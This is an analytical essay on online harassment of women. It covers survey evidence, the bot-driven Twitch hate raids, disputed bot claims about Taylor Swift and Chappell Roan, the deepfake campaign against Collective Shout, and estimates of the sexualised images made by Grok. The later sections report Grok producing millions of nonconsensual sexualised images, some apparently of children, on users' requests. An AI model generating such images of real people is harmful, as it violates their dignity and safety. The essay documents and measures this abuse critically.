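The researchers state that the results are "not generalizable". Women who have experienced online attacks have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them, which would raise the reported rates. But women who left public life because of abuse may no longer belong to the networks that circulated the questionnaire, so the survey would miss them. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The survey is good evidence that women in these professions face such attacks in many countries, and it describes the attacks in detail, but it doesn't show that 70% of the world's women journalists have experienced online violence.

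The share of surveyed women journalists and media workers who linked offline attacks to online violence rose from 20% in 2020 to 42% in 2025. The share who had experienced online violence barely changed, from 73% to 75%. The rise in offline attacks is too large to be explained by random sampling error, but neither sample was random, and a different mix of countries or jobs could also produce a rise. Still, the researchers recruited in much the same way both times, so a real increase is plausible.

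Both reports give results only for women, although 210 of the 874 usable responses came from men, so none of this shows how women's experience differs from men's.

### Surveys that include men

In general surveys of Americans, men report slightly more harassment than women. Statista's *Share of adult internet users in the United States* gives these figures:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29% | 26% |
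| 2022 | 27% | 19% |
| 2023 | 35% | 31% |

The table's figures probably come from ADL's annual survey, which aims to represent the whole adult population. ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2023) reports that 33% of adults were harassed in the previous 12 months, up from 23% in 2022. Both totals are consistent with the table. The gap between men and women varies a lot from year to year, so its exact size is not very meaningful.

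Newer surveys provide less evidence about the difference. ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024) found that severe harassment rose by four percentage points "across the board". Incogni, which sells data-removal services, worked with the National Organization for Women to survey 10,000 women, but no men, for *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026). It found that 27% of the women had experienced online abuse, up from nearly one in four a year earlier.

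Women and men differ more in the kinds of harassment they experience than in the total amount. *Online Abuse of UK MPs in 2015 and 2017* (2018) summarises Pew Research Center's findings that, among the American public, men receive more abuse, while women are more likely to experience stalking and sexual harassment and to feel upset. The paper found a gender pattern consistent with this among politicians. In Pew's *Men, women experience and view online harassment differently*, 35% of women who had experienced harassment described their most recent incident as extremely or very upsetting.

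Studies of particular professions also tend to find small differences in the total amount of abuse women and men receive. *Shooting the Messenger?* (2025), a study of replies to Spanish journalists, found no significant overall difference in harassment and hate. A journalist's perceived political leaning mattered more than gender for insults and political hate, though gender made a difference on some issues.

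### Why these findings are compatible

Overall measures of abuse can hide large differences in the kind of abuse women and men receive. *MP Twitter Engagement and Abuse Post-first COVID-19 Lockdown in the UK* (2021) found that the abusive terms people sent to male and female MPs looked much alike at first. But a search for sexist language found only four men among the MPs who received the most of it, even though men held most of the seats. ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2022) reports a similar pattern among the American public. Women experienced identity-based harassment at disproportionately high rates, even though far fewer women than men reported harassment of any kind that year.

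Studies of public tweets make it easier to miss the difference in the type of abuse women and men receive, because they can't count private messages. Over a quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had received unwanted sexual advances in private messages. If women receive more of their abuse privately than men do, studies of public tweets will overstate men's share of the total.

Severity matters too, because most counts give a death threat the same weight as a sneer. Burke-Moore and colleagues defined abuse as anything that threatens, insults, derogates, mocks or belittles someone, and acknowledged that they did not measure each tweet's severity. Men could therefore receive more abusive tweets while women receive more of the frightening ones. Pew's finding that women are more often upset is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because women and men can also react differently to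 similar messages.

Visibility explains much of the difference in raw abuse totals. In Burke-Moore and colleagues' data, the average male journalist received about 300 abusive tweets in six months and the average female journalist about 130. But the men also received about twice as many tweets overall, which is why the adjusted gap in the earlier table is 22% instead of 130%.

ElSherief, Nilizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Peer to Peer Hate*, also found that visible people attract more hate. They collected 27,330 tweets in which one user directed explicit hate speech at another. Targets had a median of 857 followers, compared with 93 for a random sample of users, and 12% had verified accounts, compared with 0.3% of the sample. Only 12% of targets had recognisably female first names, compared with 23% of ordinary users. This fits the surveys in which men report more harassment, but the researchers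 could find a first name for only about half of the accounts, and women who expect abuse may avoid using theirs. About half of the senders had used a gender-related slur, so gendered language is evidently a poor guide to how many targets are women.

Occupation may matter more than gender. Burke-Moore and colleagues found that, with gender, followers and tweets received held constant, journalists received abuse at almost 12 times the rate of footballers, and MPs at more than five times the rate. The corresponding difference between men and women was 39%. The figures of 70% for women in the UN Women survey and 31% for American women in 2023 could therefore both be correct. The first group works in exposed professions and answered about their whole working lives, while the second is a cross-section of internet users who seem to have answered about a single year.

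The evidence suggests that men in public life receive at least as much public abuse as comparable women, and often somewhat more, while women receive more abuse that is sexual or aimed at their gender. Whether women's abuse is worse overall depends on how much weight you give each kind. I expect most people would consider stalking much worse than a rude reply, a difference that tweet counts don't reflect.

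### Race and other identities

Amnesty International has the clearest figures on race and gender together. Its *Troll Patrol findings* (2018) covers tweets sent during 2017 to 778 women politicians and journalists in Britain and the United States. More than 6,500 volunteers sorted 228,000 of the tweets, and machine learning extended the results to millions more. About 7.1% of the tweets were abusive or "problematic", a total of 1.1 million over the year. Women of colour were 34% more likely than white women to be the subject of such tweets. For Black women the share was one tweet in ten, according to Amnesty's *Crowdsourced Twitter study reveals shocking scale of online abuse against women*.

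Amnesty studied only women, so its figures show a racial gap among women but not whether that gap is wider than the one among men. Racism might add the same amount of abuse to what women and men receive, or it might combine with sexism to make the abuse of women of colour even worse. Researchers would need comparable figures for men of colour and white men to tell which is true.

Men also face attacks on their identity. In Burke-Moore and colleagues' data, about 11% of the abuse sent to male footballers contained identity-based slurs, the highest share of any group and roughly twice the share for female footballers. The researchers did not break this down by the player's race, but earlier work has documented a good deal of racist abuse in football.

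A single attack can target several of a person's identities. In ICFJ's study, attackers went after Maria Ressa for her skin colour, sexuality and American citizenship as well as for being a woman. UN Women plans to publish results from its 2025 survey by race, religion and sexual orientation. Only nine non-binary people took part, so the survey will provide little information about them.

### Does gender affect the size or speed of a pile-on?

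None of these studies compares the size or speed of pile-ons against women with those against men. The total amount of abuse is a poor substitute, because ten insults a day for a year add up to the same number as 3,650 in a weekend, but only the second looks like a pile-on.

Burke-Moore and colleagues measured how abuse of women and men clustered in time. Female footballers as a group received half of their abuse on 0.5% of days, compared with 17.6% of days for male footballers. The study lasted 579 days and the women received only about 2,600 abusive tweets, so roughly 1,300 arrived in three days, and one or two events could account for all of those. Abuse of female MPs and journalists was also more concentrated than abuse of their male counterparts, but the difference was much smaller.

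The pattern is reversed for individuals. In all three professions, a larger share of men than of women received at least a third of their total abuse on a single day. Burke-Moore and colleagues suggest that some events may provoke abuse of women as a group, spread across several targets, but say the contrast needs more research.

Even a sharp peak doesn't prove there was a cascade. Thousands of supporters might insult a player after a missed penalty without having seen one another's tweets. To compare pile-ons properly, researchers would have to find women and men who faced similar accusations from accounts of similar size, then trace who joined after seeing whom. They could use this to estimate the joining rate and R separately for each gender. Without those estimates, they can't tell whether a crowd is quicker to join an attack on a woman or whether women become targets more often for certain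 kinds of accusation.

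## Bot accounts in the Twitch hate raids and the Taylor Swift accusations

Bots make it harder to trace who drew whom into an attack, because a bot posts when its operator tells it to, regardless of what other users are doing. Bots made up most of the participants in the 2021 hate raids on the streaming platform Twitch. In October 2025, according to the analytics company GUDEA, a fairly small group of accounts provoked real people into arguing about whether Taylor Swift was sending Nazi signals. The evidence is much stronger for the Twitch case than for the Swift case.

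### The Twitch hate raids

Streamers on Twitch broadcast live video, often of themselves playing a game, while viewers write in a chat beside it. The raid feature lets streamers send their viewers to another channel when they finish, usually as a friendly gesture. In a hate raid, accounts flood a streamer's chat with abuse. Most hate raids do not use the raid feature.

Two studies of these attacks share the main title *Hate Raids on Twitch*. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023) recorded 244.7 million chat messages from 9,664 popular channels between 2 and 16 September 2021. They also interviewed seven streamers who were Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and two developers of moderation tools. Cai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) analysed 55 threads and 3,944 comments from the largest Reddit forum about the platform.

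Han and colleagues started with a list of 1.3 million suspected bots compiled by Twitch users, 516 of which had posted in the recorded chats. They then searched for near-identical messages from other accounts, which brought the number of bots to 1,583. They found 60 raids on 57 channels. The median raid involved 32 bots and the largest 222. Most bots posted only once, and in most raids the burst of messages lasted less than 16 seconds. Nearly all the usernames were random-looking strings of letters and numbers, and almost 65% of the bots appeared in just one channel.

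Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, and 43 of those 59 included violent threats. Antisemitism was also common. Of the raids with anti-Black messages, 23 also promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. Messages often combined several unrelated pieces of hate, separated by symbols. Some attacked a streamer who wasn't present and tried to make that person look like an organiser of the raids.

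### Who the raiders targeted

The raiders sent much the same text to everyone, so the messages were a poor guide to who the targets were. Han and colleagues, who call this reused material "canned hate", identified only about one in ten of the raided streamers as Black, and most were white.

The raiders may have chosen channels less randomly than they chose the text of their messages. Streamers can add tags to help viewers find their channels, and in May 2021 Twitch had introduced more than 350 new ones, many of them about identity. Among the raided channels, 13.5% used an LGBTQIA+ tag, compared with 2.4% of the others. For the Black and African American tags, the figures were 9.6% and 0.2%. A program can easily search for tags, so the raiders may have used them to pick targets. But these percentages amount to only a handful of raided channels. When the researchers judged race from the streamers'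 appearance, people of colour made up 35% of the raided group and 41% of a random sample, so this comparison gives no evidence of targeting by race.

The seven streamers interviewed described more personal attacks. Six said the raiders mainly went after Black, transgender or other LGBTQ+ people. One was raided for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream. Another spent nights blocking suspected bots, 300,000 to 400,000 at a time, while attackers spread the streamer's personal information and threatened the streamer's children. Some streamers were also swatted, meaning an attacker made a false emergency call to send police to their home.

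Han and colleagues chose interviewees from the groups at the centre of the attacks, so the interviews probably describe the worst cases. The chat data, by contrast, leaves out channels that averaged fewer than 100 viewers, and nearly 99% of Twitch streams had fewer than 50. The method also searches for copied text, so it finds raids that reuse the same messages more easily than raids tailored to one person. Both kinds clearly happened, but nobody knows in what proportion.

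### How people and bots worked together

People organised some of the raids in group chats on Discord and used bots to make them larger. One developer told Han and colleagues that the raids began when a few people shouted racist abuse in a streamer's voice chat, and the streamer immediately ended the broadcast and deleted the recording. The abusers came back and spammed the text chat, and later raids became more organised and automated. Opponents of the raids joined the Discord groups under second accounts and reported the groups, until the organisers tightened security.

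Cai and colleagues describe bots that disrupted streams without writing anything. These bots, whose names began with "hoss", followed and unfollowed the same channel. Each new follow set off an animation and a sound on the stream, which annoyed viewers but broke no rule. Users shared a list of more than 1,800 of these accounts, but new ones kept appearing, with names like "hoss00312_lives_again". Every ban also put a notice in the chat, and hundreds of notices could bury the conversation.

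Other attacks needed people who could react to the streamer. In one that a viewer described, someone posted graphic images in a streamer's Discord group while the group was visible on her broadcast. Someone then announced from a second account that they had to report her to Twitch for showing the images. A third account subscribed under a name that looked identical to hers, with a capital I in place of a lowercase L, and a fourth called her a racial slur. She began to cry, and a moderator persuaded her to end the broadcast. The viewer couldn't tell whether one person or several had controlled the accounts. Another streamer reported being banned twice after strangers posted links in the chat, even though filters had hidden the links.

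When one person runs a raid with a script, no account joins after seeing another join, so the raid is not strictly a cascade. Han and colleagues place hate raids somewhere between networked harassment and "subcultural trolling", in which a group causes disruption largely for attention. If raiders want attention, a streamer's breakdown on camera probably makes another raid more likely.

### How streamers and Twitch responded

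Volunteers produced the first tools. On 14 August 2021, a developer known as Sery asked Twitch users for examples of raid messages, and within a couple of weeks built a moderation bot that checked accounts against shared block lists. About 55,000 channels installed it within two months. Another streamer built a "panic button" that cleared the chat and restricted it to paying subscribers. On 1 September, streamers held a one-day boycott to demand that Twitch do more. Han and colleagues cite one outside estimate that activity on the site fell by up to 15% that day, though one of their interviewees complained that the organisers had made no concrete demands.

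Late in the wave, Twitch added phone verification, which lets streamers require chatters to confirm a phone number. This should make bots more expensive, since new email addresses cost almost nothing. One forum user claimed that a single verified email address could support thousands of bots. Twitch also sued users over alleged hate raids, according to a Wired report that Han and colleagues cite. In late November 2022, Twitch launched Shield Mode, an official tool similar to the panic button.

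Neither study measured whether phone verification, the lawsuit or Shield Mode reduced raids. Shield Mode came out more than a year after the worst period, so it can't explain why that period ended. Phone verification and the lawsuit could have helped, but the raiders might also have lost interest. One streamer was not sure that raids had become rarer, and suspected that people had grown tired of posting about them.

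The evidence for the volunteer tools is testimony from users. One streamer told Han and colleagues that the tools helped "immensely" but did not end the raids, and Cai and colleagues found only praise on the forum for the panic button. The button makes sense against a raid that lasts for hours, but in a 16-second burst it can usually only clear the screen after the messages have arrived.

Twitch disabled the accounts quickly. When Han and colleagues later looked them up, the platform returned information on only 33. But most of the bots appeared in only one channel and posted once, so disabling them after a raid probably prevented little further abuse.

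Chat restrictions mostly hurt small streamers, because some potential viewers leave when they can't write immediately. A streamer on the forum said almost nobody would turn on email verification for this reason. Bots could also get around a followers-only rule by following a channel while it was offline. Word filters missed deliberate misspellings of slurs but blocked ordinary terms that LGBTQ+ streamers use about themselves. The panic button drives away fewer viewers because it restricts chat only during an attack.

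Defences against bots may do little to stop raids that people carry out by hand. In March 2022, streamers from Cozy.tv, a site founded by the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, organised manual raids on women and LGBTQ+ streamers. Han and colleagues judge that protections against automation would probably not have deterred these raids.

### The Nazi accusations against Taylor Swift

Taylor Swift released the album *The Life of a Showgirl* on 3 October 2025. Within days, posts accused her of secretly supporting Donald Trump or white supremacy, although she had endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024. Some posts treated the lightning bolts on a necklace from her website as a reference to the SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation.

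GUDEA, which sells companies early warnings about damaging stories online, analysed 24,679 posts by 18,213 accounts on 14 platforms. It found that 3.77% of the accounts produced 28% of the conversation. According to Rolling Stone India's *Taylor Swift’s Last Album Sparked Bizarre Accusations of Nazism*, these accounts pushed the most inflammatory claims and presented them as left-wing criticism. The company does not know who ran them.

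Activity peaked twice. On 6 and 7 October, about 35% of the posts in the sample came from accounts that behaved more like bots than people. On 13 and 14 October, after the necklace went on sale, the figure was about 40%, and conspiracy theories made up 73.9% of the conversation. If both percentages count posts, at least a third of the conversation must have been posts by ordinary accounts promoting the conspiracy theories or objecting to them.

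GUDEA thinks objections to the Nazi claim about Swift did much to spread it. In its account, the claim began on 4chan and moved through Discord and Reddit to Bluesky and X. Real users then mocked it, rebutted it or compared Swift with the rapper Kanye West. Platforms tend to show people more of whatever gets replies, so the fans who defended Swift helped spread the accusation.

A pile-on could plausibly grow this way, but GUDEA's findings don't establish that it happened here. An early post on 4chan doesn't show that later posters got the idea there, since anyone could have made the same comparison on seeing the necklace. The necklace's launch would also have produced a spike without any bots. Supporting GUDEA's account would require evidence of how many people first saw the claim in a rebuttal, and how many posts appeared only because of the suspicious accounts.

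GUDEA also reported a large overlap between these accounts and those that had attacked the actress Blake Lively, and took this as a sign of a network active in several controversies. That could be right, but people who enjoy celebrity scandals would also appear in both conversations, so the overlap is weak evidence without a comparison with ordinary users.

### What the critics said

The Verge examined the report in an article republished by Digitpatrox as *A vague study on Nazi bots created chaos*. In it, Jessica Maddox, who studies social media at the University of Georgia, points out that GUDEA had published no detailed methodology, no breakdown by platform, no example posts, and little about how it collected the sample or which statistical tests it ran. How GUDEA chose the posts matters more than the sample's size, though an average of fewer than 1,800 posts per platform is small for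 an album discussed around the world. The dates are also uncertain, since Rolling Stone gives 4 to 18 October, while Niemietz, in the New York Daily News, gives 8 to 14 October, which would exclude the first peak.

GUDEA had a commercial reason to find something alarming, because it sells the kind of monitoring that the report advertises. It offered the findings exclusively to Rolling Stone. The music critic Anthony Fantano argued in The Needle Drop's *Horrible Taylor Swift Propaganda* that the magazine had relied on one company without checking its evidence, and that the result read like an advertisement. Some of Swift's critics suspected that she had paid for the report. GUDEA's chief executive said that no outside party had requested it, and the Rolling Stone reporter said that Swift was not a client.

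Other people objected that GUDEA had dismissed real critics as bots, particularly Black women who found some of the lyrics racist. But in its report, GUDEA classed the discussion of cultural appropriation and of Swift's use of African American English as authentic, and found that most users behaved normally. Rolling Stone's article made the misunderstanding more likely by calling the accusations "ridiculous".

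The company could still have misclassified many individual accounts. The 3.77% comes to about 687 accounts. If GUDEA's software wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary users, about 350 of those accounts, or roughly half, would belong to ordinary users. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the actual error rate was higher or lower.

But Maddox did not reject the findings. She said the conversation had the usual signs of inauthentic activity, with a short, intense burst and the same phrases recurring across platforms. She also disclosed that she is a Swift fan.

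### "Non-typical", "bot" and "coordinated"

Much of the confusion comes from treating these words as synonyms.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-typical | The account behaves unlike most others in the sample | A fan who posts 50 times about one album | A comparison with ordinary accounts |
| Bot | A program does the posting | An account that automatically posts headlines | Signs of automation, such as posting at a speed no person could manage |
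| Coordinated | Several accounts follow a shared plan | Employees of a state propaganda office who reply to a critic by hand | Shared control, instructions or similarities too close to be chance |

None of the examples fits either of the other two definitions, except that the propaganda employees might also look non-typical. A Twitch raid usually fits all three definitions because dozens of new accounts post the same text within seconds.

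GUDEA's figures for Swift mainly support calling the accounts "non-typical". In the sentence Niemietz quotes, the company says that 3.77% of users showed non-typical behaviour and produced 28% of the conversation, "suggesting coordinated influence". However, a small share of users normally writes a large share of posts on social media, and this doesn't by itself suggest coordination. GUDEA's broader definition of an inauthentic account includes automated posting, identical messages and links to other accounts, but the company did not report how many of the 687 accounts showed each of these.

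The average number of posts per account is also odd. If 28% of the conversation means 28% of the posts, the non-typical accounts wrote about ten posts each. The other 17,526 accounts wrote about 17,770, or 1.01 each, so at most a few hundred of them posted more than once. Nearly everyone in the sample who kept posting about Swift may therefore have been put in the suspicious group. That could be because GUDEA found a dedicated network, because its software flags frequent posting as suspicious, or because of how it sampled ordinary users.

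The same ambiguity arose in March 2026, when the footballer Jorginho Frello blamed the singer Chappell Roan for a security guard's treatment of his stepdaughter. Roan said she had known nothing about it, and the guard said he did not work for her. GUDEA studied 100,030 posts by 54,334 users from 20 to 22 March and classified 4.2% of the users as non-typical. Those users wrote 23% of the posts, again about ten each.

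News coverage quickly began describing these users as bots. Kaye (2026), in *Chappell Roan Backlash Over Security Guard Incident Fueled by Bot-Driven Smear Campaign*, wrote that "non-typical" meant the users were likely bots. Her Campus quoted a BuzzFeed article that interpreted the term the same way, and Out's *The latest Chappell Roan scandal may have been fueled by bot-driven attacks* described suspected bots taking part in a coordinated campaign. GUDEA mentioned coordinated attacks, but alongside legitimate criticism and satire.

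Spitfire News describes another group that could look non-typical, which is paying X users who can earn money from engagement. Many of the viral posts about Roan came from these users or from celebrity news accounts. One paying user stole somebody's profile picture, invented a story about knowing Roan at school and offered to pay people who engaged with it. The thread received more than 10 million views by X's count, which may be inflated. Someone posting for money might post constantly without using automation or working with anyone else.

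### Adding accounts or provoking responses

In the branching model, the bots in a short Twitch raid supply a first wave but probably bring in almost nobody else, because throwaway accounts have few followers and the attack is over within seconds. R is therefore close to zero. An operator needs twice as many accounts to double the size of the raid, and a phone check that removes half of the accounts halves it.

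The attack that GUDEA describes would work differently. Fans who rebut an accusation do not join the attack, but they do expose others to it. Suppose an operator starts with 100 accounts, each account has an audience of 1,000, and 0.05% of the people who see the accusation join in. R is then 0.5, and the attack grows to 200 accounts. If another 0.03% of viewers post a rebuttal that repeats the accusation to their own 1,000 followers, each account that spreads the claim, whether to support or rebut it, brings in an average of 0.8 others.

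| Scenario | Starting accounts | New spreaders per spreader | Accounts spreading the claim | Attackers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots that nobody joins | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Some viewers join | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| Some join and others rebut | 100 | 0.8 | 500 | 350 |

This example, with invented numbers, shows how rebuttals can add 150 attackers without making anyone more willing to attack. The result depends on who follows the defenders. If their followers are all loyal fans who would never join, the number of attackers stays at 200 and the rebuttals only make the claim better known. Swift's fans probably have many such followers, so her case may be closer to this.

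Timing also matters more in this kind of attack. Removing the 100 accounts before they post prevents everything that follows, but a week later, real people can keep the conversation going without them.

### Whether language models wrote the posts

Neither study of the Twitch raids reports any use of language models, and the raiders did not need them. A simple script was enough to send the raiders' near-identical messages, some of which had random characters added to evade filters. A language model could have worded each bot's messages differently, and Han and colleagues' search for copied text would then have missed many of them.

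It is unknown whether the accounts in the Swift case used language models. They could have in 2025, but Rolling Stone India does not report that they did, and GUDEA released no posts for others to examine. Where coverage uses the term "AI-assisted", it refers to GUDEA's analysis, because the company used AI to find patterns in the data and help interpret the results. In the attack on Roan, some accounts did post AI-generated videos, according to Spitfire News. The videos showed her attacking the child, which never happened.

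## Generated sexual images: Collective Shout and Grok

The generated videos of Chappell Roan supported an accusation by showing something that never happened. A generated image can also be the abuse itself, such as when someone turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into pornography and sends it to her. Five Australian campaigners received images like this in 2025, during a long attack by people angry about their work. A few months later, X users used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images on a far larger scale, often of people they probably had no dispute with.

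### The attack on Collective Shout

Collective Shout is a small Australian charity that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls. In April 2025 it campaigned against No Mercy, a video game that simulates rape and incest. It then searched two online game stores, Steam and Itch.io, and found almost 500 games with tags for rape or incest. On 14 July it published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other companies to stop processing payments for stores that hosted such games. The payment companies pressured the stores. Steam removed hundreds of games, and Itch.io delisted everything tagged "not safe for work" while it rewrote its rules.

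Critics then accused Collective Shout, a women's group, of wanting to censor all adult content, according to *Gamer Gate Returns* by the Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), an Australian group that works against online hate. Collective Shout had not asked for a ban on all adult content, and it did not choose which games the stores removed. But Itch.io's decision also affected games with no rape or incest in them, so the anger had some basis. More than 260,000 people signed a petition accusing the payment companies of interfering with legal entertainment, which on its own was ordinary mass criticism.

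Caitlin Roper, Collective Shout's campaigns manager, told Delaney (2026), in *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'*, that the attack on the group's women lasted eight months. Attackers made fake pornography with her face, used Grok to digitally undress her, and generated pictures of her murder. They also sent rape and death threats and published the women's home addresses and phone numbers. In some pictures Roper wore a dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier, according to The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Her experience was unusually severe, since only 6% of the women in the UN Women survey reported deepfakes or manipulated images of any kind.

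The generated fake headlines and violent pictures probably had different effects. Melinda Tankard Reist, the group's movement director, told the journalist Place (2026) that attackers made fake newspaper headlines about the women being in court for "interfering with minors". She said people shared lies like this by the thousands. In the branching model, a convincing fake headline could raise the joining rate because it makes the target look like someone who deserves an attack. The violent pictures could make each message more frightening even if nobody new joined. However, Tankard Reist's account is a target's testimony, and an invented story without a picture might have spread just as far.

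Roper's description of the attackers fits Marwick's model fairly well. Many used their real names and faces and seemed to believe they were in the right. OHPI calls the campaign coordinated, and some people did try to recruit others. A 4chan user posted staff email addresses and told others to rape the women. A man on X published a list of the staff and urged others to "fight until they're dead". He also asked Grok where one of the women lived and where she liked to get coffee, though it is unclear whether Grok answered. These posts show small-scale organising, but hundreds of angry people could have joined without following any plan.

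Elon Musk reposted a message about the petition and added "Bravo". According to Delaney, the abuse had become personal by then, so Musk did not start it. His repost may have brought the dispute to more people, but it endorsed a complaint about payment companies, which is different from endorsing threats.

### How platforms and authorities responded

In August 2026, OHPI launched a 129-page report on the case at Australia's Parliament House, and Collective Shout released its own recommendations. OHPI's summary, *Threats of rape, murder and deepfake porn used against women*, quotes the report's author, Patrick Scolyer-Gray, who said that the platforms' moderation was inadequate, that false claims spread faster than corrections, and that abusive posts stayed up long enough to create "the appearance of public consensus". Slow removal could therefore make a pile-on larger as well as longer, though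 Sawaoka and Monin's results leave it uncertain whether more people would join on balance. OHPI helped Collective Shout during the attack and wrote the report with the group, so the report is not an independent assessment.

X removed some images and accounts, but repeatedly told Roper that other posts depicting her violent death didn't break its rules. It also suggested that she follow one of her harassers. When Roper posted some of the images to show what she was receiving, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore.

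Reporting the abuse to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can order platforms to take down harmful material, took a lot of work. Each complaint about a tweet needed five pieces of evidence, including a screenshot, two links, and proof that the target had already complained to the platform and received an answer. The group stopped at 55 complaints, which required about 275 pieces of evidence and covered only a small fraction of the thousands of threats it had received.

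Roper said eSafety mostly replied that the reports did not meet its threshold. A spokesperson told the Australian Associated Press that the commission had no power to act on abuse directed at groups, according to Michael West Media's *Activists faced ‘hellish fury’ over violent game ban* (2026). Police in Western Australia told Roper they could do nothing unless she knew who the attackers were. Federal police opened an investigation, but she said it had made no progress in more than a year.

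Other targets of image abuse describe similar problems. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people about reporting intimate images that others had made or shared without their consent. They found the platforms' reporting systems hostile, opaque and ineffective. The interviews can't show how often reporting fails, but they suggest that difficulties like Collective Shout's also occur outside political disputes.

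### How Grok put the images into the conversation

Roper's attackers had to make or find an image and then send it to her. On X, Grok could do both at once. Musk's company xAI owns X and makes Grok, which has its own public account on the platform. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let users alter photos through Grok.

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo. A stranger replies, tags Grok's account and asks it to put her in a bikini. Grok edits the photo and posts the result in the same thread, where the woman and anyone else reading the replies can see it. The stranger doesn't need editing skills or followers, because the woman's post provides the audience. The request is also public, so other users can copy its wording and try it on the same photo or someone else's.

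Websites and apps for making fake nudes had existed for years. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But anyone who made a fake nude this way still had to post it somewhere the target would see it.

### Two estimates of how many images Grok made

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported two estimates, one by The New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The Times ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to pick out images containing women and one to judge whether they were sexual. People then checked a selection by hand. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and classified them with AI assistance.

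| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1–7 January | 20,000, from 29 December–8 January |
| Total images by Grok | 4.4 million, 31 December–8 January | 4.6 million, 29 December–8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

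Almost two million of the three million images in CCDH's estimate are of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. That is close to the Times's figure, so most of the difference between the two estimates comes from images the Times did not set out to count.

CCDH's extrapolation multiplies the share in the sample by the total number of images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts, which were 12,995 sexualised images in all, including 101 that seemed to show children:

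all sexualised images = 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3 million

sexualised images of children = 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. If the sample was truly random, the estimate of three million would have a 95% margin of error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is much less certain because it comes from only 101 images, and the corresponding range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

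Classification errors could affect the estimate more than chance. CCDH says the 101 images appear to depict children, but a 17-year-old can be hard to tell from a 19-year-old in an edited picture. The estimate would fall to about 18,700 if 20 of the images actually showed adults, and it would rise if the reviewers missed some children. The 23,000 figure is therefore safer to treat as a central estimate than as a minimum.

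"Sexualised" also covers a wide range of images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes CCDH's definition, which includes photorealistic pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. A bikini picture that someone requested of themselves would count. Both estimates classify only the finished images, which do not show whether the person consented or even exists. The number of people Grok sexualised against their will is therefore unknown, though the Times found that they included celebrities and ordinary users.

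### Who the users asked Grok to alter

The users' requests show more about their intentions than the images do. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a group that investigates online abuse, examined one hour of requests on 7 January. Of 1,625 requests to alter a picture of a man or woman, 1,168 (72%) were about women. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men. Users also asked Grok to make men look fat, childish or ridiculous, and to turn them into ethnic caricatures such as a "terrorist".

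CIR searched by keyword for abusive requests, so its sample can't be used to estimate what share of all requests were abusive. The sample was also small. Grok was posting about 20,000 images an hour on average during those days, and CIR found fewer than a tenth as many requests. Women were the subject of about 79% of the sexual requests in CIR's data, but another study found a similar gender split. AI Forensics analysed 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

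More than half of the requests in CIR's sample used similar or repeated wording. CIR suggests that, for male targets, this points to dogpiling and coordinated harassment. The repetition could also mean that users saw a prompt work in one thread and copied it into another. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the repeated requests concerned the same person.

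### One target or many

Whether the Grok images amount to pile-ons also depends on how many show the same person. Three million images could be one image each of three million people, or a hundred images each of 30,000 people. Only the second case would look like a large number of pile-ons, and neither estimate gives the number of images per person.

Most of the Grok images were probably mass image abuse, in which many users each pick their own target. People copied one another, so the practice spread in something like a cascade, but the attacks did not focus on one person. Collective Shout's case was a pile-on because the crowd shared an accusation and kept returning to the same five women. A single image can still do serious harm without a crowd. *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis* (Posetti and Williams, 2026) describes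 a generated video that showed the British MP Jess Asato being drugged in preparation for rape. Asato campaigns for tougher laws against this kind of abuse.

Users sometimes targeted the same person with Grok. On 7 January, an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old activist and poet. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism in the United States, users then asked Grok for graphic images of her, and it produced one of her in a bikini. The center calls this the latest of several waves of gendered abuse directed at Good after her death. This looks much more like a pile-on, although nobody has traced whether later users joined because they had seen earlier images.

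Grok's design made this kind of joining easy. Someone who saw an edited photo in a thread could immediately reply with a request for a more extreme version. In the branching model, that would raise the joining rate among people who were willing to abuse the target but not to spend an hour with editing software.

### Whether Musk's posts caused the surge

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts. It published more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many, including nearly 600,000 on the peak day, according to Conger and colleagues.

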